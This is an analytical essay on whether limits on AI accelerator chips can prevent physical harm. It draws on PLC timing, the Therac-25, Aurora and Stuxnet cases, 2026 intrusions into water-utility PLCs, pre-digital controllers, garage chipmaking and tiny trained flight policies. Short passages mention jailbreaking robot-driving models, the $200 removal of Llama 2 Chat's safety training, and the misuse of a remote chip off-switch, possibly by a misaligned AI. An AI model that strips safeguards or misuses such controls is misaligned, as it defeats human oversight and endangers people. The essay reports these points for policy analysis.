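The MicroLogix 1400 runs a typical program of about a thousand words in 0.7 milliseconds, and the smaller MicroLogix 1100 takes 1.5 milliseconds, according to Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix Programmable Controllers Selection Guide* (2019). The older MicroLogix 1000 had 1 KB of memory for program and data together and ran 500 instructions in 1.5 milliseconds (Rockwell Automation, 2009). A newer small PLC from Siemens's S7-1200 series takes 0.08 microseconds for a yes-or-no instruction and 2.3 microseconds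 for a calculation with decimals (Siemens, 2022). At 2.3 microseconds each, the eight operations of a PID update would take about 18 microseconds.

### Why predictable timing matters more than speed

If a switch changes just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC won't read the change until the next cycle. The worst-case response time is therefore about two cycles, and engineers have to design for it.

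A light curtain in front of a press shows why. When a hand breaks the beams, the press has to stop before the hand arrives. The international standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance by multiplying the total stopping time by the speed of the hand, which it takes to be 2 metres a second at close range, and adding an allowance. A controller that always answers within 10 milliseconds adds 20 mm to the distance. A computer that usually answers in 1 millisecond but occasionally pauses for 200, perhaps to tidy its memory, adds 400 mm. It is faster on average and much worse for the job. (Factories generally give this job to a specially certified safety controller, which has even stricter timing.)

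A faster processor often wouldn't shorten the response time by much. One version of the MicroLogix 1100 takes mains-voltage inputs and can need 20 milliseconds to register that a switch has closed. Two cycles of its program add 3 milliseconds, so an infinitely fast processor would cut the total only from 23 milliseconds to 20, leaving aside messages and the output relay.

Buyers also care about whether the computer can withstand harsher conditions than those in a data centre. Rockwell Automation's 2019 guide rates the MicroLogix 1100 for temperatures from −20 to 65°C and for shocks of 30 times the force of gravity, and lists a certification for places where flammable gas may be present.

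### What the faster chips are for

Many newer machines have much faster chips than these, mostly for work other than moving the actuator. Even the MicroLogix 1100 has a network port, a small screen, a web server and the ability to send email. Its 128 KB of memory for logging data is many times as large as the 4K reserved for the control program. Newer versions of Marlin support 32-bit boards, which Marlin's own description calls "much faster", but its developers have also kept improving support for 8-bit boards. Since 32-bit microcontrollers now often cost as little as 8-bit ones, a designer may choose one without needing the extra speed.

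Version 3.3 of ArduPilot's multicopter software no longer fitted on its old ATmega2560 boards, and the project eventually dropped the whole chip family, according to its archived instructions. Some versions of the current software exceed 1 MB, four times the old chip's program memory. For boards with too little memory, the project leaves out some of the less common features, as ArduPilot's *Firmware Limitations on AutoPilot Hardware* explains. This suggests that much of the growth came from options a given aircraft may never use. The old boards can still fly with the old software, and ArduPilot's *APM 2.5 and 2.6 Overview* remains online for people who own them.

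Convenience for programmers also affects the choice of computer. *Hacking the APM2 Part 4* describes connecting one of these boards to a 1 GHz computer running Linux. The reasons included the old chip's limits and the pleasure of writing code with all of Linux's tools and libraries.

Some of the extra computing improves control rather than comfort. Later ArduPilot boards correct a multicopter's motion 400 times a second instead of 100 and use more demanding calculations to combine their sensor readings, so they cope better with wind and with a faulty sensor. Steering by camera takes still more computing, and flight controllers that use neural networks are a separate case. The extra speed makes no practical difference when opening a valve, closing a breaker or running a pump.

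### Small computers and serious damage

A PDP-11/23 minicomputer with 32K of memory controlled the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the standard account by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reports an estimate that the first patient received 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal single treatment.

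The machine did harm without being attacked, because its software had faults and its makers relied on that software for protection that earlier models had built into separate hardware. Leveson and Turner found one of the same faults in the older Therac-20, which also used a PDP-11. There, independent circuits cut the beam off, and the fault at worst blew fuses. The difference in harm therefore came from the hardware between the computer and the beam.

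In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory ran the Aurora test to find out whether someone could damage a large generator through its controls alone. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test and released more than 800 pages of records about it in 2014. The engineers used a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator and a digital protective relay, a small computer that monitors an electrical line and operates a circuit breaker. In the department's video, the generator shakes violently and pours out smoke. The test wrecked the generator. The relay only sent signals to the breaker, and all the energy that caused the damage came from the generator and the grid.

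Stuxnet was a malicious program that interfered with Siemens S7-300 and S7-400 PLCs at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. These PLCs controlled centrifuges, which spin fast to separate uranium isotopes. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security used international inspectors' reports to find that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They judged Stuxnet a plausible cause but could not prove it, partly because this model of centrifuge often broke on its own.

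Stuxnet is also the case that least supports the idea that physical sabotage takes few resources. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the attack required the planning, intelligence and money of a state, and that it only briefly slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. Preparing the attack was the demanding part, and the people who did it had no large AI models to help them. The PLCs that carried out the attack were ordinary factory equipment.

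These three famous cases show that serious damage does not require a powerful controller. The damage depended on what the controller was connected to and whether anything independent of the controller could prevent it. The cases cannot establish how damage relates to computing power in general, because people remember them for the damage.

### Water utilities in 2026

From 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven American states reported that intruders had interfered with their MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 PLCs, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Staff could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. The effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The federal Cybersecurity and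 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported that some places had to tell residents to boil their water and that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

The count grew over the following weeks. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cited sources who put the number of states at a dozen or more, and officials who suspected a link to hackers backed by Iran. In late August, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported the first federal figure, more than 100 systems targeted in July. EPA (2026) had already announced a joint alert in April about disruption to control equipment at water and wastewater plants, which the agencies attributed to people affiliated with Iran.

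Most of the known consequences were modest. In Braham, Minnesota, public works staff noticed a malfunction in the well supplying the town's water tower and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds two days' supply. In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran those sites manually until they had fixed the problem. Both accounts come from ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* notes that officials had found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

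According to the FBI and EPA, the effects varied widely depending on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, what the equipment did, which of the two models the utility had, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. The model made some difference, but both models run small programs in about a thousandth of a second. A full water tower and a crew who knew how to work the pumps by hand did more to limit the harm than any property of the chip.

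### The equipment already in place

The utilities had already bought the PLCs and wired them through relays to pumps, so the intruders did not have to supply any of the hardware that caused the flooding. The same was true of the centrifuges at Natanz. Someone who can send commands to existing equipment needs no new chip for the last stage of an attack, so a rule about who may buy chips would not stop them at that stage.

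A huge number of PLCs are already in use. The United States alone has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and water is only one of the industries that use PLCs. Banning new sales of a controller may make the ones already in use easier to misuse if the ban also ends the maker's support. The FBI and EPA urge utilities to plan replacements for devices that their makers no longer sell or support, because these devices get no more security updates and intruders routinely target them.

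Anyone who wants a new controller can easily buy one. Siemens lists the CPU 1211C, a PLC that weighs 292 grams and has 75 KB of memory, as an active product with the export classification EAR99H. EAR99 is the US category for goods that export law covers but the control list does not name, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence. Exporting an H200 to China, however, requires one.

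Accelerators may still have been used to prepare attacks. US agencies claimed that people who targeted Siemens controllers in 2026 used AI tools in their preparations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*. If the attackers used a large model, it probably ran on accelerators in a data centre, where rules about chips could in principle have applied.

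## Can a machine be commanded without a modern chip?

Factories, railways and power stations had used automatic controls for decades before the first PLC appeared around 1969 and Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Their controllers worked with spinning weights, compressed air, relays or transistors, and engineers still choose some of these for new equipment.

### Weights, gyroscopes and compressed air

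In 1788 James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, which millers already used on windmills, to hold a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

In the simplest version, the balls hang g/ω² below the hinge, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and ω is the speed in radians per second. This distance is 24.8 cm at 60 turns a minute and 20.5 cm at 66. A 10% increase in speed therefore lifts the balls by more than 4 cm, which is more than enough to work a valve.

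The governor is a proportional controller, so it can't remove an error completely. Under a heavier load the balls must hang lower to let in more steam, and the engine settles at a slightly slower speed.

Aircraft had automatic control before they had practical radios. The Sperry Corporation developed a gyroscopic autopilot in 1912, and Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one in France on 18 June 1914. A spinning wheel tends to keep its direction when the aircraft around it tilts. The autopilot used this relative movement to work the elevators and rudder hydraulically until the aircraft was level again. The US Navy later funded a pilotless flying bomb based on Sperry's gyroscopes. The bomb first flew in 1917 but never went beyond development.

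By about 1940, instrument makers sold controllers that computed the whole PID formula with compressed air. A sensor moves a small plate towards or away from a nozzle that leaks air. As the plate gets closer, less air escapes and the pressure behind the nozzle rises. A tube carries this pressure to a diaphragm, which pushes on a valve. Bellows filled with the same air push the plate back as the pressure rises, and this keeps the command proportional to the error. A second set of bellows fills slowly through a narrow opening and supplies the integral term. A narrow opening in the supply to the first set adds the derivative term.

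In 1942, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols of the instrument maker Taylor published the tuning method that Atmel describes for its microcontrollers. Refineries still move many valves with compressed air, even where a computer calculates the command. Air makes no sparks, and if the supply fails, a spring can push the valve to its safe position.

### One bit in a motor starter

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Engineers can build rules by wiring relay contacts together. Two contacts in a row pass current only if both are closed, which makes an AND. Two contacts side by side make an OR. A contact that opens when the magnet has power makes a NOT.

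Many workshop saws and compressors have a start-stop circuit that uses one relay and two buttons:

1. Current flows through the stop button until someone presses it, but the start button blocks it from going further.
2. An operator presses start. Current reaches the relay's coil, and the relay closes the heavy contacts that feed the motor. It also closes a small extra contact beside the start button.
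3. The operator lets go of start. Current now reaches the coil through the extra contact, so the motor keeps running.
4. The operator presses stop. The coil loses its current and every contact opens. Letting go of stop changes nothing, because the extra contact is now open too.

As a formula:

motor (next) = [start OR motor (now)] AND NOT stop

| Start button | Stop button | Motor now | Motor next |
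|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Released | Off | Off |
| Released | Released | On | On |
| Pressed | Released | Either | On |
| Either | Pressed | Either | Off |

When nobody is touching the buttons, the motor is on or off depending on which button someone pressed last, so the circuit holds one bit of memory. A power cut resets this bit to "off", so a saw can't start by itself when the power returns, as it could with an ordinary light switch.

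Larger relay systems repeat the same pattern. A lift that serves six floors has six buttons in the car and ten on the landings, so it needs 16 latches to store its calls, plus some relays for position and direction. In a railway interlocking, a signal's relay gets current only through contacts that close when the points are set, the track ahead is empty and all conflicting signals are red. A train's wheels short-circuit a small current in the rails, which opens the track contact. A broken wire or a flat battery also opens this contact, so the most likely failures turn the signal red. This is one reason many railways still use relay interlockings.

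A change of car model could mean rewiring whole walls of relays in a factory, so in 1968 General Motors asked suppliers for a replacement that was easier to change. The result was the PLC, whose programming language copied the relay diagrams that electricians already knew.

Relays compare worst with chips when used as memory. Replacing the ATmega328P's 2 KB of working memory with latches would take 16,384 relays, one per bit. At half a watt each, they would draw up to 8 kilowatts.

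### One amplifier as a controller

An operational amplifier, or op-amp, multiplies the voltage difference between its two inputs by 100,000 or more. Engineers reduce this gain to a controlled level by feeding part of the output back to the minus input.

Take the earlier oven, with a target of 200°C and a reading of 190°C. If a sensor gives a hundredth of a volt per degree, the measurement is 1.90 volts, and a knob can set the target at 2.00 volts. The measurement goes to the minus input and the target to the plus input, each through a 10,000-ohm resistor. One 200,000-ohm resistor connects the output to the minus input, and another connects the plus input to ground. The output settles at the voltage that makes the two inputs equal:

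output = (200,000 ÷ 10,000) × (2.00 − 1.90) = 2.0 volts

If 10 volts means full heater power, 2 volts means 20%. The PID formula's proportional term gave the same answer for this oven.

The circuit has no clock and no program, and it responds within millionths of a second. Replacing the feedback resistor with a capacitor in a similar circuit makes an integrator, so four or five op-amps can compute the whole PID formula. Changing the gain requires changing a resistor, and the output drifts a little with temperature. Op-amps usually come as chips, but a classic one contains only about 20 transistors.

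### Why nuclear regulators still ask for hardwired protection

In hardwired equipment, fixed circuits rather than a program determine the response. Suppose four sensors monitor a reactor's pressure, and the reactor should shut down if at least two report that the pressure is too high. Six AND gates, one for each pair of sensors, and one OR gate can make that decision. A single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

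An engineer can test all 16 combinations of inputs in a morning, but nobody can test a program that thoroughly, because even 2 KB of working memory has 2^16,384 possible states. Installing several identical computers protects against a broken part but not against a fault in the program they share.

British regulators raised concerns about the control systems of the UK EPR, the reactor design that EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes how EDF and its partner AREVA responded. The companies lowered the reliability they claimed for the computers and added manual controls and a backup called the "Non-Computerised Safety System". They also arranged for the main protection system to send data to less critical systems without receiving any from them.

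A "non-computerised" safety system may still contain complex chips. ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* records the companies' commitment to use a different technology from the computers. The commitment excludes microprocessors but allows chips whose internal circuits an engineer configures after manufacture, if the companies supply extra evidence. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* identifies UNICORN as the backup's platform, separate from the two computer platforms that help run the plant.

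A later reactor design puts hardwired protection in a higher safety class than the UK EPR did. Safety systems in these designs fall into three classes, and class 1 is the most demanding. In the UK EPR, the main computer-based protection system was class 1 and the non-computerised backup was class 2. Rolls-Royce's design for a 470-megawatt reactor has a hardwired protection system in class 1 and another protection system in class 2. ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) calls this use of hardwiring an "exemplar" that considerably reduces the risk of a cyber attack with unacceptable radiological consequences. The assessment covered an early version of the design, and much of the detailed evidence was still to come.

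A hardwired circuit has no program, so an intruder on a network can't reprogram it. For the same reason, the circuit can't run a licence check or report its own use, so the mechanisms proposed for accelerators don't work on it.

### How few transistors a processor needs

Hardwired circuits suit jobs that never change. For anything else, a processor is far more convenient, and early ones were tiny by today's standards.

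| Chip | Year | Transistors | Nominal feature size | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 10 µm | About 190 |
| MOS 6502 | 1975 | 4,237 | 8 µm | About 255 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 80 billion | "4 nm" (a trade name, not a measured width) | About 98 million |

The H200 has about 35 million times as many transistors as the 4004. Sources differ slightly on the 4004's count, and the table uses the figure from TechSpot's *This college student made his own processor in a home garage*. The 6502 ran the Apple II and the BBC Micro. Its transistor count includes 1,019 that act as resistors.

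These counts leave out memory, which a working controller also needs. A simple read-only memory uses roughly one transistor per bit, so storing Atmel's 534-byte PID routine would take about as many transistors as the entire 6502. Fast working memory usually takes six transistors per bit, so the ATmega328P's 2 KB would need about 98,000.

Eric Schlaepfer rebuilt the 6502 from separate transistors on a circuit board measuring 30 by 38 cm, about 7,000 times the area of the original chip. An H200 built with the same transistor density would cover 2.2 square kilometres. *The MOnSter 6502* (Schlaepfer and Evil Mad Scientist Laboratories) puts the cost of the 6502 board at $2,000 to $4,000, mostly for buying and assembling thousands of tiny parts. The board draws up to 10 watts, much of it for its 313 indicator lights. Its larger transistors take longer to switch, so it runs at about 50 kHz, a twentieth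 of the original's speed.

Even 50 kHz is enough for some useful control. Atmel's PID routine takes 877 cycles on a microcontroller. It would take more on the 6502, which has no multiply instruction, perhaps ten times as many at worst. At that worst case, the replica would run between five and six PID updates a second, close to the rate at which Marlin adjusts a 3D printer's heater. That is too slow for a multicopter, which would crash with fewer than about a hundred updates a second.

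The replica doesn't show that people can do without chip factories, because its builders bought every transistor. Of the working transistors, 630 came four to a chip because nobody sells the required type individually anymore.

### Chips from a garage and from universities

In 2018, while still at school, Sam Zeloof made a six-transistor amplifier chip, the Z1, in his parents' garage. *Second IC* describes the Z1 as an op-amp, so in principle a home-made chip could do the oven's proportional control. His next chip, the Z2, is a ten-by-ten grid for testing transistors, not a processor as TechSpot's headline suggests. Its 100 transistors have the same 10 µm feature size as the Intel 4004.

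Zeloof's raw materials came from industry. He paid $45 for 25 silicon wafers on which a factory had already laid the two most delicate layers. He writes that no supplier will ship photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmaking depends on, to a home address.

Zeloof had matched the 4004's feature size, but his yield was far lower. Of the 15 Z2 chips he had made, he knew of at least one that worked completely and at least two in which about 80% of the transistors worked, though he had no proper yield data. If one in 15 chips with 100 transistors works, and defects occur at random, the chance that all 2,300 transistors of a 4004 work is roughly (1/15)^23, or about 1 in 10^27. Even if five of the 15 had worked, the chance would be only about one in a hundred billion. For half of all 4004-sized chips to work, no more than about one transistor in 3,300 can be bad. At that rate, 97% of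 Zeloof's test chips would have worked completely.

The Hacker Fab, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to make chipmaking equipment cheap and easy to copy. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's $3,000 machine, which projects circuit patterns onto silicon with details as small as 2 µm. Comparable commercial machines start at about $100,000. The group has used its machine to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5 µm gates. The $3,000 covers only this machine, and making a chip also requires furnaces, chemicals and a way to deposit metal.

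Each exposure takes eight seconds and covers about 1.04 by 0.58 mm. A chip the size of the original 6502 would need 32 exposures per layer, which would take a little over four minutes. That would be practical, but the software can't yet automatically stitch exposures together across several layers. Alignment is accurate only to about 5 µm, which is coarser than the smallest details the machine can print.

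The machine also contains chips more advanced than any it can make. A microcontroller positions the silicon, a neural network on a PC finds the alignment marks, and a Texas Instruments projector chip with an array of microscopic mirrors forms the pattern. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the projector kit is often out of stock.

Students at the University of Waterloo and the University of California, Irvine, have reproduced the machine. Irvine Hacker Fab (2025) describes itself as part of a network that also includes MIT. Waterloo Hacker Fab aims to make chips with 10 µm gates within 24 hours but has not yet done so.

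Zeloof has since gone into business with the chip designer Jim Keller. Their company, now called Fab2, plans to mass-produce small fabs that make prototypes in hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. The company draws patterns with an electron beam, which is precise but so slow that a single step on one small chip can take far longer than a leading commercial machine needs for an entire wafer. The method suits prototypes and short runs.

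### Almost any fab, or no fab at all?

A critic of chip controls could claim that almost any fab can make the controllers that dangerous machines need, or that no fab is needed at all. The first claim is mostly right. Any commercial fab running today can make chips with finer features than Intel could in 1971, when it released the 4004, and gets far better yields than someone making chips in a garage. A complete microcontroller is harder to make than a 4004, mainly because reprogrammable memory takes extra manufacturing steps that not every fab offers. Switching a fab to a new product also takes time.

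A thermostat, a motor starter or a fixed-sequence controller can be built without a chip fab, and so can a programmable computer. Konrad Zuse's Z3, finished in Berlin in 1941, used about 2,600 relays and no transistors. It took about 0.8 seconds to add and 3 seconds to multiply, so one PID update would have taken about 13 seconds, which might be fast enough to control a large water tank.

The alternatives have costs besides slowness:

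| Controller | Typical response | Size | Common trouble | How to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal governor | Around a second | Tens of centimetres | Friction and wear | Adjust weights or linkage |
| Pneumatic PID | Tenths of a second or more | A shoebox, plus a compressor | Dirt and leaks | Turn screws, or replumb |
| Relays | About 10 ms per relay | A matchbox per relay | Worn contacts | Rewire |
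| Op-amp circuit | Millionths of a second | A few centimetres | Drift with temperature | Change resistors |
| 6502 from separate transistors | About 0.02 ms per clock cycle | 30 × 38 cm | Thousands of soldered joints | Load a new program |
| ATmega328P | About 0.00006 ms per clock cycle | Under 1 cm for the bare chip | Faults in software | Load a new program |

One-off builds are also little evidence that chips can be made in volume. A country cut off from ordinary chips would need millions of microcontrollers, far more than any garage or student lab can make. Someone who wants only one has no reason to build it, because a broken toaster may contain a working one.

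The logic is also the easiest part to improvise. A multicopter needs small motion sensors and transistors that can switch large currents thousands of times a second, and neither Zeloof nor the university groups have made such parts. Relays can't replace the power transistors. Even if a relay could switch 100 times a second, one that lasts a million operations would wear out in under three hours. The motors need magnets, copper wire and good bearings. For a new, light, fast-moving machine, a shortage of these parts could matter more than a shortage of processors.

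Existing pumping stations and steelworks already have these parts, and much of their equipment works slowly or simply switches on and off. Even if no microcontrollers were for sale, an electrician could still start the pumps with a relay and two buttons.

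## Which parts of a dangerous act still need powerful chips?

Supporters of accelerator rules can accept that an electrician needs only a relay and two buttons to start a pump. Their main reply to the mismatch argument is that the rules are meant to limit who can build and run capable AI models, and that the means to run a motor were never scarce.

Deciding on a dangerous act is separate from carrying it out. Deciding means working out which command will have the desired effect. Carrying it out means sending that command through a controller and a power stage to an actuator. In computer chess, choosing a good move can take billions of operations, but the move itself is only 12 bits: six for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it goes to. A robot arm needs the same equipment to make the move whether it is good or bad.

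A limit on accelerators can therefore prevent a dangerous act if deciding what to do requires an accelerator and the limit takes effect before the decision is made. Whether both conditions hold depends largely on where the machine's commands come from. The table compares keeping accelerators from the people concerned in advance with switching the accelerators off once the act is under way.

| Source of the commands | Limiting accelerators in advance | Switching them off midway |
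|---|---|---|
| A large model sends them live | Prevents the act if no person or smaller model could do the same job | Interrupts the act, though the machine may not stop safely |
| A large model writes a plan or program once | Prevents the act if the limit comes before the plan and nobody could write it otherwise | Does nothing once the plan is finished |
| A small trained model runs on the machine | Usually does nothing | Does nothing |
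| A person, a timer or an ordinary program | Does nothing | Does nothing |

### Live commands from a large model

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable one in November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Another model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each took.

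Switching off the accelerators that command a robot like this would interrupt its work, because it needs a constant supply of new commands. What happens next depends on the simpler controllers in its joints and in the machines around it. A milling machine running Grbl would finish the moves it had already received. A conveyor whose last command was "run" would keep running, unless an engineer had set a timeout like a PLC's watchdog. A two-legged robot might fall over if its balance depended on the model. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers, or even a misaligned AI, could misuse a remote off-switch for chips, which could endanger people in some scenarios.

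Whoever runs the model can also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that robots inherit the weaknesses of the language models that drive them. One weakness is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. DeepMind has published a test with several hundred dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, and an earlier robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网. The 99.5% score doesn't show how well Gemini Robotics 2.5, a different model, would resist them.

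A person can drive a robot or a crane by remote control, so commanding a single machine may not require a large model. Accelerators matter more to someone who wants to command a thousand machines at once and doesn't have a thousand willing operators. If each machine needs part of an accelerator's capacity while it works, the supply of chips limits the size of the fleet. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that lets robots of different makes hand tasks to each other, so this kind of coordination is no longer hypothetical, although the example involves only two robots.

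### Plans that outlast the model

A large model can also do all its work before any machine moves, for example by writing the program for a PLC or the list of moves for a milling machine. Ten thousand moves at 30 characters each take up 300 KB, less than a typical phone photo. A copy of that file on a memory stick would still be usable if every accelerator in the world were switched off.

Limiting access to powerful chips in advance can work here, but only if the limits come in time and the person couldn't get the plan any other way. These limits make most sense against people who lack the resources that Stuxnet's makers had.

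The accelerators are needed only once if the plan works the first time. A program for a common 3D printer probably will, because thousands of people own the same machine and have published its dimensions. A plan for an old, heavily modified chemical plant probably won't, so someone would have to consult the model again after each unexpected result, and a restriction imposed between attempts could still stop the work. The harder the plant is to predict, the longer the accelerators will be needed.

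Refusals are a less reliable safeguard when people can download the model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a language model that Meta had published.

### A flying skill in 2,084 numbers

The reply's weakest point is its assumption that skilled behaviour needs a large computer. Some skills need one only during training, and others don't need one at all.

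In robotics, a policy is a function that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers can write one by hand, such as a PID controller, or train a neural network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good behaviour. This training usually takes place in simulation. Afterwards, the machine only has to run the finished network.

*Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how much computation training can move out of the control loop. The researchers compared a trained policy with a form of model predictive control on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, starting from 100 random states, some of them upside down. The trained policy hit the ground in 4% of the trials and the predictive controller in 71%. Evaluating the policy took about 7 millionths of a second, compared with about 1,000 millionths for one step of the predictive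 controller. The comparison somewhat favors the policy, because the predictive controller relied on a linear approximation that is poor when the aircraft is upside down.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023), in *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, reduced the training to 18 seconds on a 2020 MacBook Pro. They then ran the policy on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor. Its maker, Bitcraze, lists the chip as an STM32F405, a 32-bit microcontroller with a clock speed of 168 MHz and 192 KB of working memory. The team trained ten policies from different random starting points, and all ten flew without crashing. After longer training, they compared a policy with hand-designed controllers on a figure-eight course. The table gives the average error in metres:

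| Controller | Slow lap (15 s) | Normal lap (5.5 s) | Fast lap (3.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Best hand-designed controller | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Trained policy | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The trained policy was clearly better only on the fast lap. For slower flying, a good hand-designed controller was at least as accurate and needed no training.

Knowledge of the machine mattered more than extra computing. A Crazyflie's motors take a moment to reach a commanded speed. When Eschmann and colleagues left this delay out of the simulation, none of the ten policies could fly, even with ten times as much training.

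That policy suited one model of aircraft. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained one that can fly almost any quadrotor:

1. They generated 1,000 imaginary quadrotors with different weights, sizes and motors.
2. They trained a separate "teacher" policy for each of them.
3. They trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 teachers without telling it which aircraft it was flying. The network has 16 memory values, which it uses to work out how the aircraft responds.

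The finished network has 2,084 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, the cheapest of which costs $49. It steadied one after a blow tipped it past 90 degrees, and it kept control with mismatched propellers and in wind gusting to 10 metres a second. Even on the quadrotor with the weakest processor, it needed less than 10% of the available computing power. On the normal figure-eight lap, a Crazyflie quadrotor strayed 0.19 metres on average, only slightly more than the 0.17 metres under the policy trained specially for it.

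By a rough count, one update takes only 1,952 multiply-accumulates, so little hardware is enough. At 100 updates a second, the rate used in training, that makes about 195,000 a second. An H200's peak rate is 2.5 billion times as high. At four bytes per parameter, the network takes up 8.3 KB, which would fit in the program memory of the ATmega328P. But this 8-bit chip does floating-point arithmetic slowly and would have to be roughly three times as fast to keep up. To run the network on it, somebody would first have to convert the network to 8-bit integers, which might make it fly badly.

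Training took about 34 hours for the teachers and 1.9 hours for the final network, all on one consumer laptop. Even if the laptop's processor had managed 3 trillion operations a second throughout, the total would be under 4 × 10^17 operations. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, asked developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, over 250 million times as many. Limits on accelerators would not have prevented this training, and switching accelerators off would not affect an aircraft that is using the network.

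The network does only part of a pilot's job. It holds a position or follows a path, but a person or another program has to choose the path. In the indoor tests, cameras around the room also measured the aircraft's position or how fast it was moving, and sent it that information. These experiments show that carrying out an action skilfully can take little computing, but they give much less evidence about how much computing it takes to decide what to do.

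A dangerous act that involves no AI needs no accelerator chips. Faulty ordinary software caused the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, and the Aurora test used commands that engineers had worked out themselves. Preventing such acts requires safeguards on the machine or a watchful colleague.

### Skills that need more room

The skill of flying fits in a small network because it is narrow. The RAPTOR network takes in 22 numbers and puts out four, and the same laws of physics govern every flight. A network has to store more when its task depends on recognising many objects or knowing many facts. The table compares RAPTOR with three published models that have broader skills.

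| Model | Job | Parameters | Hardware that can run it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | Keeps a quadrotor on course | 2,084 | The flight controller of a $49 quadrotor | About 36 hours on a laptop |
| MobileNetV2 (2018) | Names the main object in a small picture | 3.4 million | A phone | Roughly 10^18 operations |
| Gemma 3 1B (2025) | Reads and writes text | 1 billion | A Raspberry Pi 5 | Roughly 10^22 operations |
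| OpenVLA (2024) | Moves a robot arm according to a camera picture and a written instruction | 7 billion | A gaming graphics card | 64 data-centre accelerators for two weeks, starting from an existing language model |

Gemma 3 1B is a small language model that Google lets anyone download. Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 MB. That is over 15,000 times the program memory of an ATmega328P, but it fits in the memory of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. The Pi has to read all 500 MB from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Its memory can deliver about 17 GB a second, so the model can write at most about 34 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

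Training the same model takes far more computing. Google used 2 trillion pieces of text, and the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece, which gives 1.2 × 10^22 operations in total. One H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about a year. The Raspberry Pi would need more than 2,000 years, even if it ran at peak speed and had enough memory. A limit on accelerators could have kept someone from training this model, but now that the model exists, such a limit can't prevent people from running it.

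Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of such models, and they recommend other policies for those models. They also give AlphaFold 2 as an example of a specialised model that took little computing even to train. It predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, and it needed about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, a leading language model from 2023.

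A small language model on a cheap board is still a poor planner. Gemma 3 1B can turn "open the second valve" into a command that a PLC can execute, but it would not reliably predict how a particular plant's safety systems will respond. For that, somebody would want a much larger model, an engineer or the manual.

### What a general-purpose robot needs

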